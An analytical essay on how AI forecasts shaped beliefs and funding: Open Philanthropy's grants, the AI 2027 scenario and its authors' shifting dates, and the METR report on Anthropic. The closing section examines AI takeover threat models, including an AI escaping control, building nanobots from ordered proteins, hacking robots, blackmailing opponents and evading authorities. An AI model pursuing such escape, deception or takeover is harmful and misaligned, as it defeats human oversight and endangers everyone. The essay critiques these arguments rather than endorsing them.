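Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that he saw the reports as earnest attempts to work out what was true and to let others engage with the reasoning. He did not simply agree with them, but he was glad somebody was arguing at that level of detail.

Yudkowsky accepted that the people involved were earnest, but he complained that they were trying to keep their beliefs free of what "plays well with our funders and friends" without realizing that this is very hard. "There are higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error," he wrote. He also argued that a report's effect depends on its label. He probably wouldn't have objected if Open Philanthropy had called the forecast obviously wrong but possibly worth building on.

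Cotra's caveats fell well short of that, and readers deferred to the report anyway. Shah acknowledged that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, but he attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. He added that rationalists defer to Yudkowsky in much the same way.

Two other participants doubted that the beliefs were bad. The forum user titotal pointed out that neither human-level AI nor ruin had happened yet. Matthew Barnett thought people were forgetting how demanding Cotra's definition was, and gave 2045 as his own median for economic growth of 20% to 30% a year. Because her definition is so demanding, her 2050 forecast should be compared cautiously with forecasts of AI that merely matches human workers.

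### Whether the beliefs controlled the grants

Shlegeris gave the most direct answer about funding. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AI and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two figures. Many staff gave those scenarios extra attention because they thought they could do more good in them. In his view, Open Philanthropy's AI safety work would have looked completely different if it had simply done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than 30 years away and less than 10% likely to be ruinous.

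As evidence, he cited what Karnofsky wrote in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much priority to give AI. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He wrote that without this belief AI would "probably still be a focus area", but that the belief was important to prioritizing AI as highly as the funder planned to. The belief in at least a 10% chance by 2036 was therefore load-bearing for how much priority AI received, but probably not for whether Open Philanthropy worked on it.

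A small chance of early AI can justify most of a budget. If there is a 15% chance of AI by 2036, and a grant does ten times as much good in that case as it would if AI came later, then 64% of the grant's expected value comes from the early scenario. A grantmaker who accepted every number in Cotra's report could reasonably spend most of her time on dates that are unlikely according to the report.

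Karnofsky said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the funder should do if AI was ten, five or three years away, and he thought a 10% to 50% chance of it arriving by 2036 was plenty to justify urgent action. He compared himself to a trader who can decide whether to buy a stock without knowing the full distribution of its future price. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, because many of them wanted less policy work and more money spent as fast as possible.

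### Yudkowsky's rejoinders

None of this satisfied Yudkowsky. He compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While someone else tries to get the passengers into lifeboats, the man announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week. The passengers would have been better off without him, even if he also sets money aside for lifeboats. Whether planning for early AI excuses Open Philanthropy therefore depends on what would have happened if the organization hadn't existed. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that people would have taken MIRI any less seriously. He thought only ChatGPT got people to take AI risk seriously, and that from then on the weight of Open Philanthropy's opinions did more harm than good.

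He also argued that a funder's beliefs affect the work even when its grants target the right scenario. If grantmakers tell researchers that AI is probably far off and won't kill everyone, but that they would like some papers just in case, he expects the resulting papers to do net harm. The funder selects people who are comfortable with that outlook, and those people know "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He noted that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for challenges to its views on AI, the prizes went to entries arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He said he could have predicted this, and judged by the funder's own later views, it was the wrong direction.

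Shah had evidence against the charge that researchers conformed to Open Philanthropy's views. When he worked at a Berkeley research center that Open Philanthropy funded, he asked a member of Open Philanthropy's staff what they believed about a question. They declined to tell him because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. The refusal shows that the funder was aware of the problem, but Shah conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway.

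Yudkowsky suspected that even professional forecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Another participant replied that these forecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy did. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have predicted a higher cost. Yudkowsky suggested that Open Philanthropy might have been signalling that it wanted forecasts of slower progress than its own, though he also moved somewhat toward thinking that the forecasters were honest but bad at predicting AI.

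Shlegeris asked whether the claims he had made were actually cruxes for Yudkowsky. This was a reasonable question, because Yudkowsky had asked who controlled the money and then met Shlegeris's answer with arguments about reputation and the quality of the funded work. Yudkowsky had said from the start that the funder's publicity mattered to him too, so this wasn't exactly a change of subject. But he seems to have had several reasons for his low opinion of Open Philanthropy, each sufficient on its own, so evidence about grants alone was unlikely to change it much.

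### The model's part in beliefs and in grants

Karnofsky stated his 10% figure in 2016, three years before Cotra began her report, so the report can't have produced the belief that he said drove the priority of AI. It served as a consistency check on that belief, since her 15% by 2036 was consistent with his figure. Karnofsky later named the report as the biggest input to his timelines apart from trust, so it could have been load-bearing for his median even though the belief that mattered most for grants was already in place.

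In a document about his worldview, Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy had designed its process so that key individuals, including him, had major influence over its causes and grants. Outsiders who wanted to predict its funding would therefore have learned more from his views on the next 20 years than from the median forecast in a staff member's report.

Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest on how large the response should be. In the grant example, changing the chance of AI by 2036 from 15% to 50% raises the early scenario's share of the value from 64% to 91%. The grantmaker would still target the same scenario, but the grant would be worth more than twice as much, which could justify a larger budget or less patience. If a funder's leaders had believed Kokotajlo's version of the spreadsheet in 2020, they might have supported similar projects on a very different scale.

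Some decisions didn't depend on timelines. One participant said that, according to its published account, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. If so, even a perfect forecast of timelines might not have changed that grant.

Nobody in the dispute sorted Open Philanthropy's grants by the scenario each was meant for. Shlegeris gave his sense of where most of the money went and said he had backed up only some of his claims. Grant write-ups from before November 2022 that state an expected date or level of risk would be a much better test of his account than anyone's memory, including Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him about MIRI's chances.

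## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' changing dates

The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs relied heavily on people's memories, but members of the AI 2027 team have repeatedly published their forecasts, with dates and reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in early 2027. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and its AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months, and humanity survives.

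The story came with supplements, including a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding at an AI company faster and more cheaply than its best programmers. When the team published in April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028, the dates by which they put the chance of this milestone at 50%. Each author also had a personal median, and these differed from the start. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the team defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

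### How the scenario got its date

In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team began writing in early 2024, with a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median at the time, which was 2027. As Lifland remembers it, Kokotajlo's view rested on intuitions about long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps and to notice and correct mistakes along the way. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most other things, that developers had hardly begun to train it for long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued.

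The team finished a draft of the scenario in December 2024. The data behind the best-known version of the timelines model came out in March 2025, so that version can't have produced the scenario's date.

By publication, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives two reasons for leaving the story in 2027: he still considered that year the most likely, and "it would be annoying to change". Lifland also told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

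The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The team added a note explaining this to the scenario's front page in November 2025. Before or soon after that, several news articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the team's change of mind look bigger than it was.

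Some of the supplements did determine what went into the story. The team forecast computing power early and copied the numbers into it. They listed hypotheses about the AIs' goals and used the one they thought most likely, though Lifland recalls giving it only 10% or 20%. The takeoff forecast, which covers the period between automated coding and superintelligence, influenced how far apart the milestones were. But Lifland said the timelines and takeoff supplements were otherwise mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". A critic who refuted the timelines model would therefore be refuting the team's explanation of 2027, not their original reason for choosing it.

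### The time-horizon model

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of coding tasks, or estimates how long they would take, then gives the same tasks to the AI. AIs do well on tasks that take people a minute and worse on longer ones. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, called the AI's 50% time horizon. The AI 2027 model used a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

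The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with him, chose a month and a half. The simulation calculated how long the horizon would take to reach that length, added some months for the AI to become cheap, and adjusted for AI speeding up AI research. It ran many times with different settings to produce a range of dates.

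Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to slower growth. The next table shows how much this choice matters, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the adjustments for cost and faster research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if doublings take equally long | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
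|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Unlimited | Infinitely many | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's much stricter requirement takes 28 months longer to meet than Jurkovic's on the exponential curve, but only about eight months longer on the superexponential curve. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Someone who accepts this curve will therefore expect a superhuman coder before 2030, almost regardless of what they think such a coder must be able to do.

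Lifland's main argument for the curve is that the horizon must eventually become infinite. He thinks AI will at some point beat the best human at practically any task of any length, so there will be no length at which it usually fails. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some stage. He also thinks that someone who can do a 100-year project needs few new skills to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks requires many.

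This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually speed up, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. Lifland told AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little empirical support and several other people disagreed, so he gave the two curves similar weight. The 10% figure was an even cruder estimate that seemed "roughly reasonable".

The estimate of how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence also relied on judgment. For each milestone, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without the new AI, then divided that time by how much the AI would speed up research. If the humans would need three years and the AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* says intuitive judgment is necessary because there isn't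 enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and forum user, published a critique of the timelines model almost as long as the model's own write-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high quality. titotal objected mainly to the model's structure, especially its superexponential curve, rather than to any one setting.

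He showed that the curve reaches infinity at the same time whatever horizon it starts from. Another user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the horizon of an AI that can do essentially nothing. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although its median moved to 2035. A model that gives such an AI any real chance of matching the best programmers within two years depends little on what AI can do now.

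titotal also objected that the team had neither explained the 10% figure nor allowed for uncertainty about it, even though few other settings mattered as much. Lifland's next version of the model did allow for uncertainty about it. And titotal doubted that longer tasks become progressively easier for AI, because the internet is full of tutorials for short tasks and has few for projects that take a year.

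Companies used to hold finished models back for longer before releasing them. The team had suggested that this made the true growth in horizons faster than it looked, but it makes the growth slower. If the older models were ready months before release, progress from them to the newest models took longer than the gap between their release dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The most embarrassing criticism was of a graph that the team had posted on Twitter, which showed time horizons rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal found that the curve didn't match the simulations. Lifland and his colleagues agreed in their reply that it was "not closely representative" of a typical run that reached a superhuman coder in that month, and apologized. Many readers would have taken the curve for the model's output, but it was only an illustration of the model.

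In its reply, the team was less apologetic about judgment calls. The other version of the model, which the team preferred, estimates when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, then adds time for the gaps between doing well on a test and doing the real job. The team agreed that it was guessing the top score, but thought this was better than not fitting a curve at all. It conceded that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the model.

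### Three readings of the exchange

The team may have fitted the model's settings to their intuitions. A reader who commented on a draft of the critique called the model a formalization of the team's beliefs. He thought this was fine, and even useful, but that it wouldn't convince anyone who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and get an infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland accepted that forecasts will depend on such intuitions until people agree on a trend and how to extrapolate it.

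But a forecaster can use intuition to estimate an input, such as how much harder a week's work is than a day's, without choosing the final date in advance. Lifland admitted that 10% just seemed reasonable, which is evidence that his intuitions were about the inputs rather than the date.

The model can also be read as a consistency check. Kokotajlo had expected AGI in about 2027 since late 2022, long before the model existed. The model showed that a superhuman coder in 2027 was compatible with the trend in time horizons, under some assumptions he found plausible. But under other plausible assumptions, the same trend is compatible with a much later date.

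The remaining possibility is that the model changed its authors' minds. The best evidence is in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 list of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past forecasts. In December 2024, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he had expected. He moved it to 2031 when the finished versions gave 2027 and 2028. If he had been choosing settings to match his existing view, the results shouldn't have surprised him.

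Kokotajlo moved the other way, lengthening his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He gave as his main reason the argument behind the RE-Bench version of the model, which would make that argument load-bearing for the change. But he added that he was probably convinced by it because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", meaning that training ever-larger models on more text had begun to look less rewarding. If he is right, the slowdown might have lengthened his timelines even without the argument.

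The model therefore seems to have been partly load-bearing for Lifland's median in 2025, and much less so for Kokotajlo's. It wasn't load-bearing for the scenario's choice of year. Each reading of the exchange is mostly about a different one of these three dates, which may be why neither side persuaded the other about whether the model's flaws mattered.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

The table combines the January 2026 list with the team's later updates. The medians are for AGI, but most of the model outputs are for the automation of coding, which the team expects first. From December 2025 on, those outputs are for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough at coding that a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AIs. This is a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder.

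| Date | Model output | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Stated cause of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | None yet | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| Dec 2024 | Early versions, sooner than Lifland expected | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: the model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| Apr 2025 | 2027 and 2028 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the argument behind the model. Lifland: its results |
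| Jul–Aug 2025 | Later, after corrections | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: largely agreed with another forecaster. Lifland: the corrections, and signs that AI tools slow programmers down |
| Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | 3 to 5 years later than the April 2025 model | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | Kokotajlo: progress slower than in the scenario. Lifland: the new model |
| Apr 2026 | Sooner | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and impressive new AIs |
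| Aug 2026 | Similar dates from three methods | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New methods and data |
| Nov 2026 | Feb 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, after filtering | 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 (range across authors) | Same range | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Both men's views changed mostly before the model existed. In 2021, Lifland's median for transformative AI was about 2060. He assumed then that people who worked on AI safety were biased toward short timelines, or had joined the field because they already expected transformative AI soon. He moved his median to 2050 in 2022, after AI did far better on two benchmarks than he had predicted, and to 2038 by January 2024. His median had changed by 25 years in total by mid-2024, compared with four years over the following year, when he had the model.

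Kokotajlo's median fell even further, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022. His list also includes a forecast from before Cotra posted her spreadsheet, which his exchange with Yudkowsky about it lacked. In early 2020 he gave human-level AI a 40% chance by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2050. In November 2020, two months after Cotra's draft appeared, he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This fits his memory that the spreadsheet had shifted his intuitions. But GPT-3 came out in the same period, and a point of no return could come before AGI.

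### Two kinds of lengthening in 2025

By the end of 2025, the team had replaced the model with a new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from smaller estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Lifland explained on AXRP that the old model had also wrongly assumed that doubling the pace of research would double the pace of software progress, even though researchers find the easy improvements first. In his extreme example, an AI that sped up research a millionfold would still achieve little if algorithms were already close to the limits of efficiency.

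Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. This shift is about as large as the change in the model's forecast, and he attributed it to corrections to the old model and early results from the new one. But he also cited signs that AI tools were slowing programmers down, so the corrections may not account for the whole shift.

He also adjusted the model's new output. His all-things-considered median was about a year and a half later than the model's for an automated coder, and about a year and a half earlier for AGI. His AGI median was earlier because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip research and the wider economy. These adjustments show that he didn't treat the model as infallible, though his median followed its corrections too closely for him to have been ignoring it.

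Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years over the same period, but roughly a year and a half of that came before the new model. In August 2025 he endorsed the reasoning of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, after a conversation with him. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer if companies successfully scaled up a newer kind of training. Companies did scale it up, but no large jump followed. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days but slower than he had considered possible.

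By November, Kokotajlo was explaining his change of dates by saying that the world was moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario. Anyone following METR's graph could have reached the same conclusion without a simulation. If the team had never found the errors in the old model, his median would probably still have moved much of the way, and Lifland's would have moved less.

The team also considered cruder methods than the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), another write-up of the December model, notes that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The team gave this extrapolation some weight in their all-things-considered views, although nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

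### How a new system became a new setting

The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team had added newly released AIs to the data and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

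Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. The forecasting model converted the shorter horizon into an earlier date, but the shorter horizon itself came from his own judgment of Opus 4.6, which the model doesn't measure. Someone equally impressed by Opus 4.6 might have moved her date by six months without a model. So when an author changes a setting, gets a new output and then reports a new belief, the belief doesn't necessarily depend on the model. The same impression may have led the author to change both the setting and the belief.

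Other evidence included the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had passed $2.5 billion annualized within nine months of its release. Some researchers at AI companies, whom the team respected, also kept predicting automated research even sooner than the team did. The team deferred to these predictions a little, disclosed that it had done so, and noted that many other researchers disagreed.

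The scenario had also become evidence about timelines. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff. They called this an additional method of forecasting timelines. This is an unusual use for an illustration, and it was possible only because the scenario made specific claims that might turn out wrong.

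### Choosing settings without looking

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating the date so that it could rely less on time horizons. AIs were close to the top of METR's range of tasks, and people disagreed about what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which became the preferred method, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work because of AI.

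In the simplest version, the extra speed from AI doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speedup would correspond to an automated coder. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives an automated coder around May 2028.

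Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would have given late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the trend was slower. That choice made his simple model's date about six months later.

All three methods gave much the same date for an automated coder, which struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the settings without working out what they implied. The update says in a footnote that the team might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, but did their best "not to look at results". Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own settings for uplift.

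This is a good practice that makes deliberate fitting less likely, but it can't make the three methods fully independent. Kokotajlo had worked on such models for years, so he knew which settings bring the date forward, and he had published a median of mid-2028 only months earlier. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its forecast of computing power. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than separate estimates by three people would be.

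The authors then adjusted the model's output to reflect their own views. Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder one month earlier and became slightly more confident, because the three methods agreed with one another and with his tracking of the scenario, which put actual progress at about 75% of the predicted pace. Lifland moved his date later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. He noted that the same instinct had helped him in 2025, when he kept a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder although the model gave December 2028. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecasts for the first time, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

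The team's dates barely moved when it replaced its main source of evidence, METR's time horizons, which as recently as April it had called the best single piece of evidence about automated coding. One would expect this if revenue, uplift and time horizons were each enough to support the team's belief, but also if the belief had influenced its choice of settings. The team chose the settings blind, which makes the first explanation more likely, but only somewhat.

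Kokotajlo and Lifland also continued to disagree with each other. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update pointed out that their forecasts of AGI had not drawn closer together, even though the date was getting nearer. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and another reply from the team admitted to growing "angst" about it. The two men had shared a model, its code and most of their data for well over a year, but they still differed in their judgment about the settings and about what the model leaves out. That difference seems to account for most of the years between their forecasts.

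### November 2026

Less than three months later, the dates moved sharply earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected such a researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

For the report on Anthropic that influenced them most, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an account on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps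 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself.

Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 0.7, so METR's figures lead to an AI-driven speedup of around 1.7. The team compared this with a model run that roughly reproduced AI 2027's trends. That run reached 1.7 in about April 2027, so the real world seemed to be five months ahead. In August, the team had judged that AI's contribution to software research was among the areas where reality lagged furthest behind the scenario.

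Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model's probability of a 1.7 speedup by November 2026 had been below 4%. Fewer than 40 in 1,000 simulated futures would have matched what the team now believed was happening, and the filtered median of February 2027 comes only from those. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because the speedup in the remaining runs grew more slowly than in most of the runs that matched November alone.

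When an observation is this unlikely according to a model, either the model or the observation is probably wrong. The team trusted METR and looked for the fault in the model, but reached no firm conclusion. The team's belief therefore changed first, and they then used the model to help work out what followed from it. Filtering was a sensible way to do that, but it makes the output depend on unusual runs of a model the team had just found to be wrong about something important.

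The report is hard for outsiders to check. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging the report's main conclusions, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers speed up. According to 凤凰网, the team acknowledged that a public graph supports the figure of 1.9, but that there is much less public evidence for the 80% guess and the resulting 1.7. If AI accounted for only 40% of the extra speed, the AI-driven speedup would be about 1.4, and many more of the simulated futures, including slower ones, would pass the filter.

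The 2027 date would still have some support without the 80% guess. One of the team's simpler extrapolations assumed no further acceleration from automation and still predicted a superhuman AI researcher before the end of that year, because recent progress had been so fast. Another extended Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI was doing, and gave late 2027. But these methods also used evidence from Anthropic, so they would all be less reliable if the company's internal measurements were misleading or its progress was unusual.

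Mowshowitz thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks whether readers really needed three people from METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. If he is right, the report mattered partly because it made existing evidence credible, and people who already trusted the companies had less reason to change their minds when it appeared. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

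The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about how much people were inferring from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he says he thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. His larger objection is that the report is about automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that does research superbly to one that beats experts at everything. They expect that step to need data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect.

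The objection is stronger against the team's forecast of AGI than against its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. In the team's model, AGI is a further milestone that faster AI research brings closer, so evidence of faster research moves both dates earlier. A sceptic who rejects that link could accept every number in METR's report and expect automated AI research in 2027, but barely change her date for AGI.

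## Which parts of the case for AI catastrophe its authors rely on

Few people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe report their probabilities as regularly as the AI 2027 team reports its dates, but several have made the same arguments for years, before and after critics attacked them. When an author answers a refutation by saying the argument was only an illustration, readers can check how the author used it in earlier texts.

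### Paperclips

Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach into them, including people. Bostrom uses it to illustrate the claims that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. *Superintelligence* argues for both claims in a separate, earlier chapter. If a critic says that no company would build such a machine, Bostrom can fairly reply that it was only an example.

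That reply wouldn't answer *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which questions whether real AIs would pursue any goal so relentlessly. Grace agrees that a perfectly consistent maximizer would be dangerous. Someone who wants everything red and someone who wants everything to be cubes could settle for red cubes, but they would still fight over energy if there wasn't enough for both projects. But a system can reliably bring about a result without seizing every opportunity to do so. An ordinary thermostat just keeps a room at 68 degrees, while one that was more like a maximizer would upgrade the house, buy research, and eventually build a mining empire to do it.

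Grace thinks customers may prefer AIs closer to the ordinary thermostat, because a maximizer with slightly wrong instructions causes expensive side effects. An AI closer to the thermostat might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who would plan and forecast but wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains. If she is right, replacing paperclips with Walmart's profits doesn't fix the argument, because she objects to the general claim that the example illustrates.

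### Nanotechnology

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with an internet connection could easily become overwhelmingly powerful without relying on human infrastructure. His usual "concrete example" is nanotech. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and air. These spread through the atmosphere, get into people's blood, and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something better.

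titotal, the physicist who later criticized the AI 2027 model, reviewed research on building such machines in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. He then attacked Yudkowsky's chemistry in *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Yudkowsky had told general audiences that flesh is weaker than diamond because "static cling" holds proteins together. titotal replied that the backbone of every protein consists of covalent bonds, the same strong kind as in diamond, and that weaker forces help hold the folded shape in place.

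Yudkowsky answered that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, so steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. But he conceded that bone doesn't fit this explanation well, because its bonds are strong and its weakness comes more from its irregular structure. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* adds that materials can be strong in different ways, and that a large diamond crystal withstands impacts less well than some materials made of proteins. A protein engineer called the static cling claim "obviously incorrect as a matter of fact", but still thought it a pretty good analogy for how proteins work.

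These corrections don't show that the machines are impossible, and titotal wrote an accurate two-sentence version of the argument for Yudkowsky to use. titotal's own view depended on whether such machines would work in practice. Attempts to build them from diamond have failed so far, and he thinks one reason is that diamond is stiff, while enzymes need to be flexible to work.

Other defenders replied that the case for catastrophe needs only some route to power, which doesn't have to be nanotechnology. An AI could wait until robots are common in homes and factories and then hack them. Paul Christiano has described how people could lose control of AI without any exotic biology or nanotechnology. This is a fair reply to someone who concludes from the chemistry that humanity is safe. *AGI Ruin* supports it, having already called nanotechnology an example.

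Yudkowsky doesn't treat every route to catastrophe as interchangeable. When a reader suggested engineered pandemics as a more believable example, he said that they couldn't replace nanotechnology in his larger argument. An AI that killed everyone before it had its own factories would lose the people who keep its computers running. His argument therefore needs some technology that quickly gives the AI an independent industrial base. One sceptic pointed out that this is the step people want evidence for.

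How quickly an AI could build an industrial base also matters for policy. If it could do so within weeks and in secret, governments have to act before anyone creates it, but if it has to wait for millions of robots, they may have years to notice the danger and change the rules. An author who gives up nanotechnology can still say that AI might take over, but if she also says that there will be no warning, she is still relying on nanotechnology or something equally fast.

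### The takeover story in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* devotes the second of its three parts to a story in which an AI called Sable escapes human control and wipes out humanity. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* says that the story "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. *Why did you pick this setup?* states that the "arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case".

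The researcher Gary Marcus objected in his review that the story strings together unlikely events. The AI, Sable, makes biological weapons and blackmails anyone in its way, the victims give in, and the authorities don't notice. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that readers will find such a story more probable than it is. But defenders of the book replied that Sable doesn't need every step to succeed, because it tries several approaches and keeps backups.

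Both points can be correct. A plan with five steps, each of which has a 50% chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that could try twenty such plans independently would succeed at least once about 47% of the time. The weak point in the defenders' reply is the assumption that the plans are independent. A failed attempt might alert people and make the next one harder, or all twenty plans might need the same access to a laboratory.

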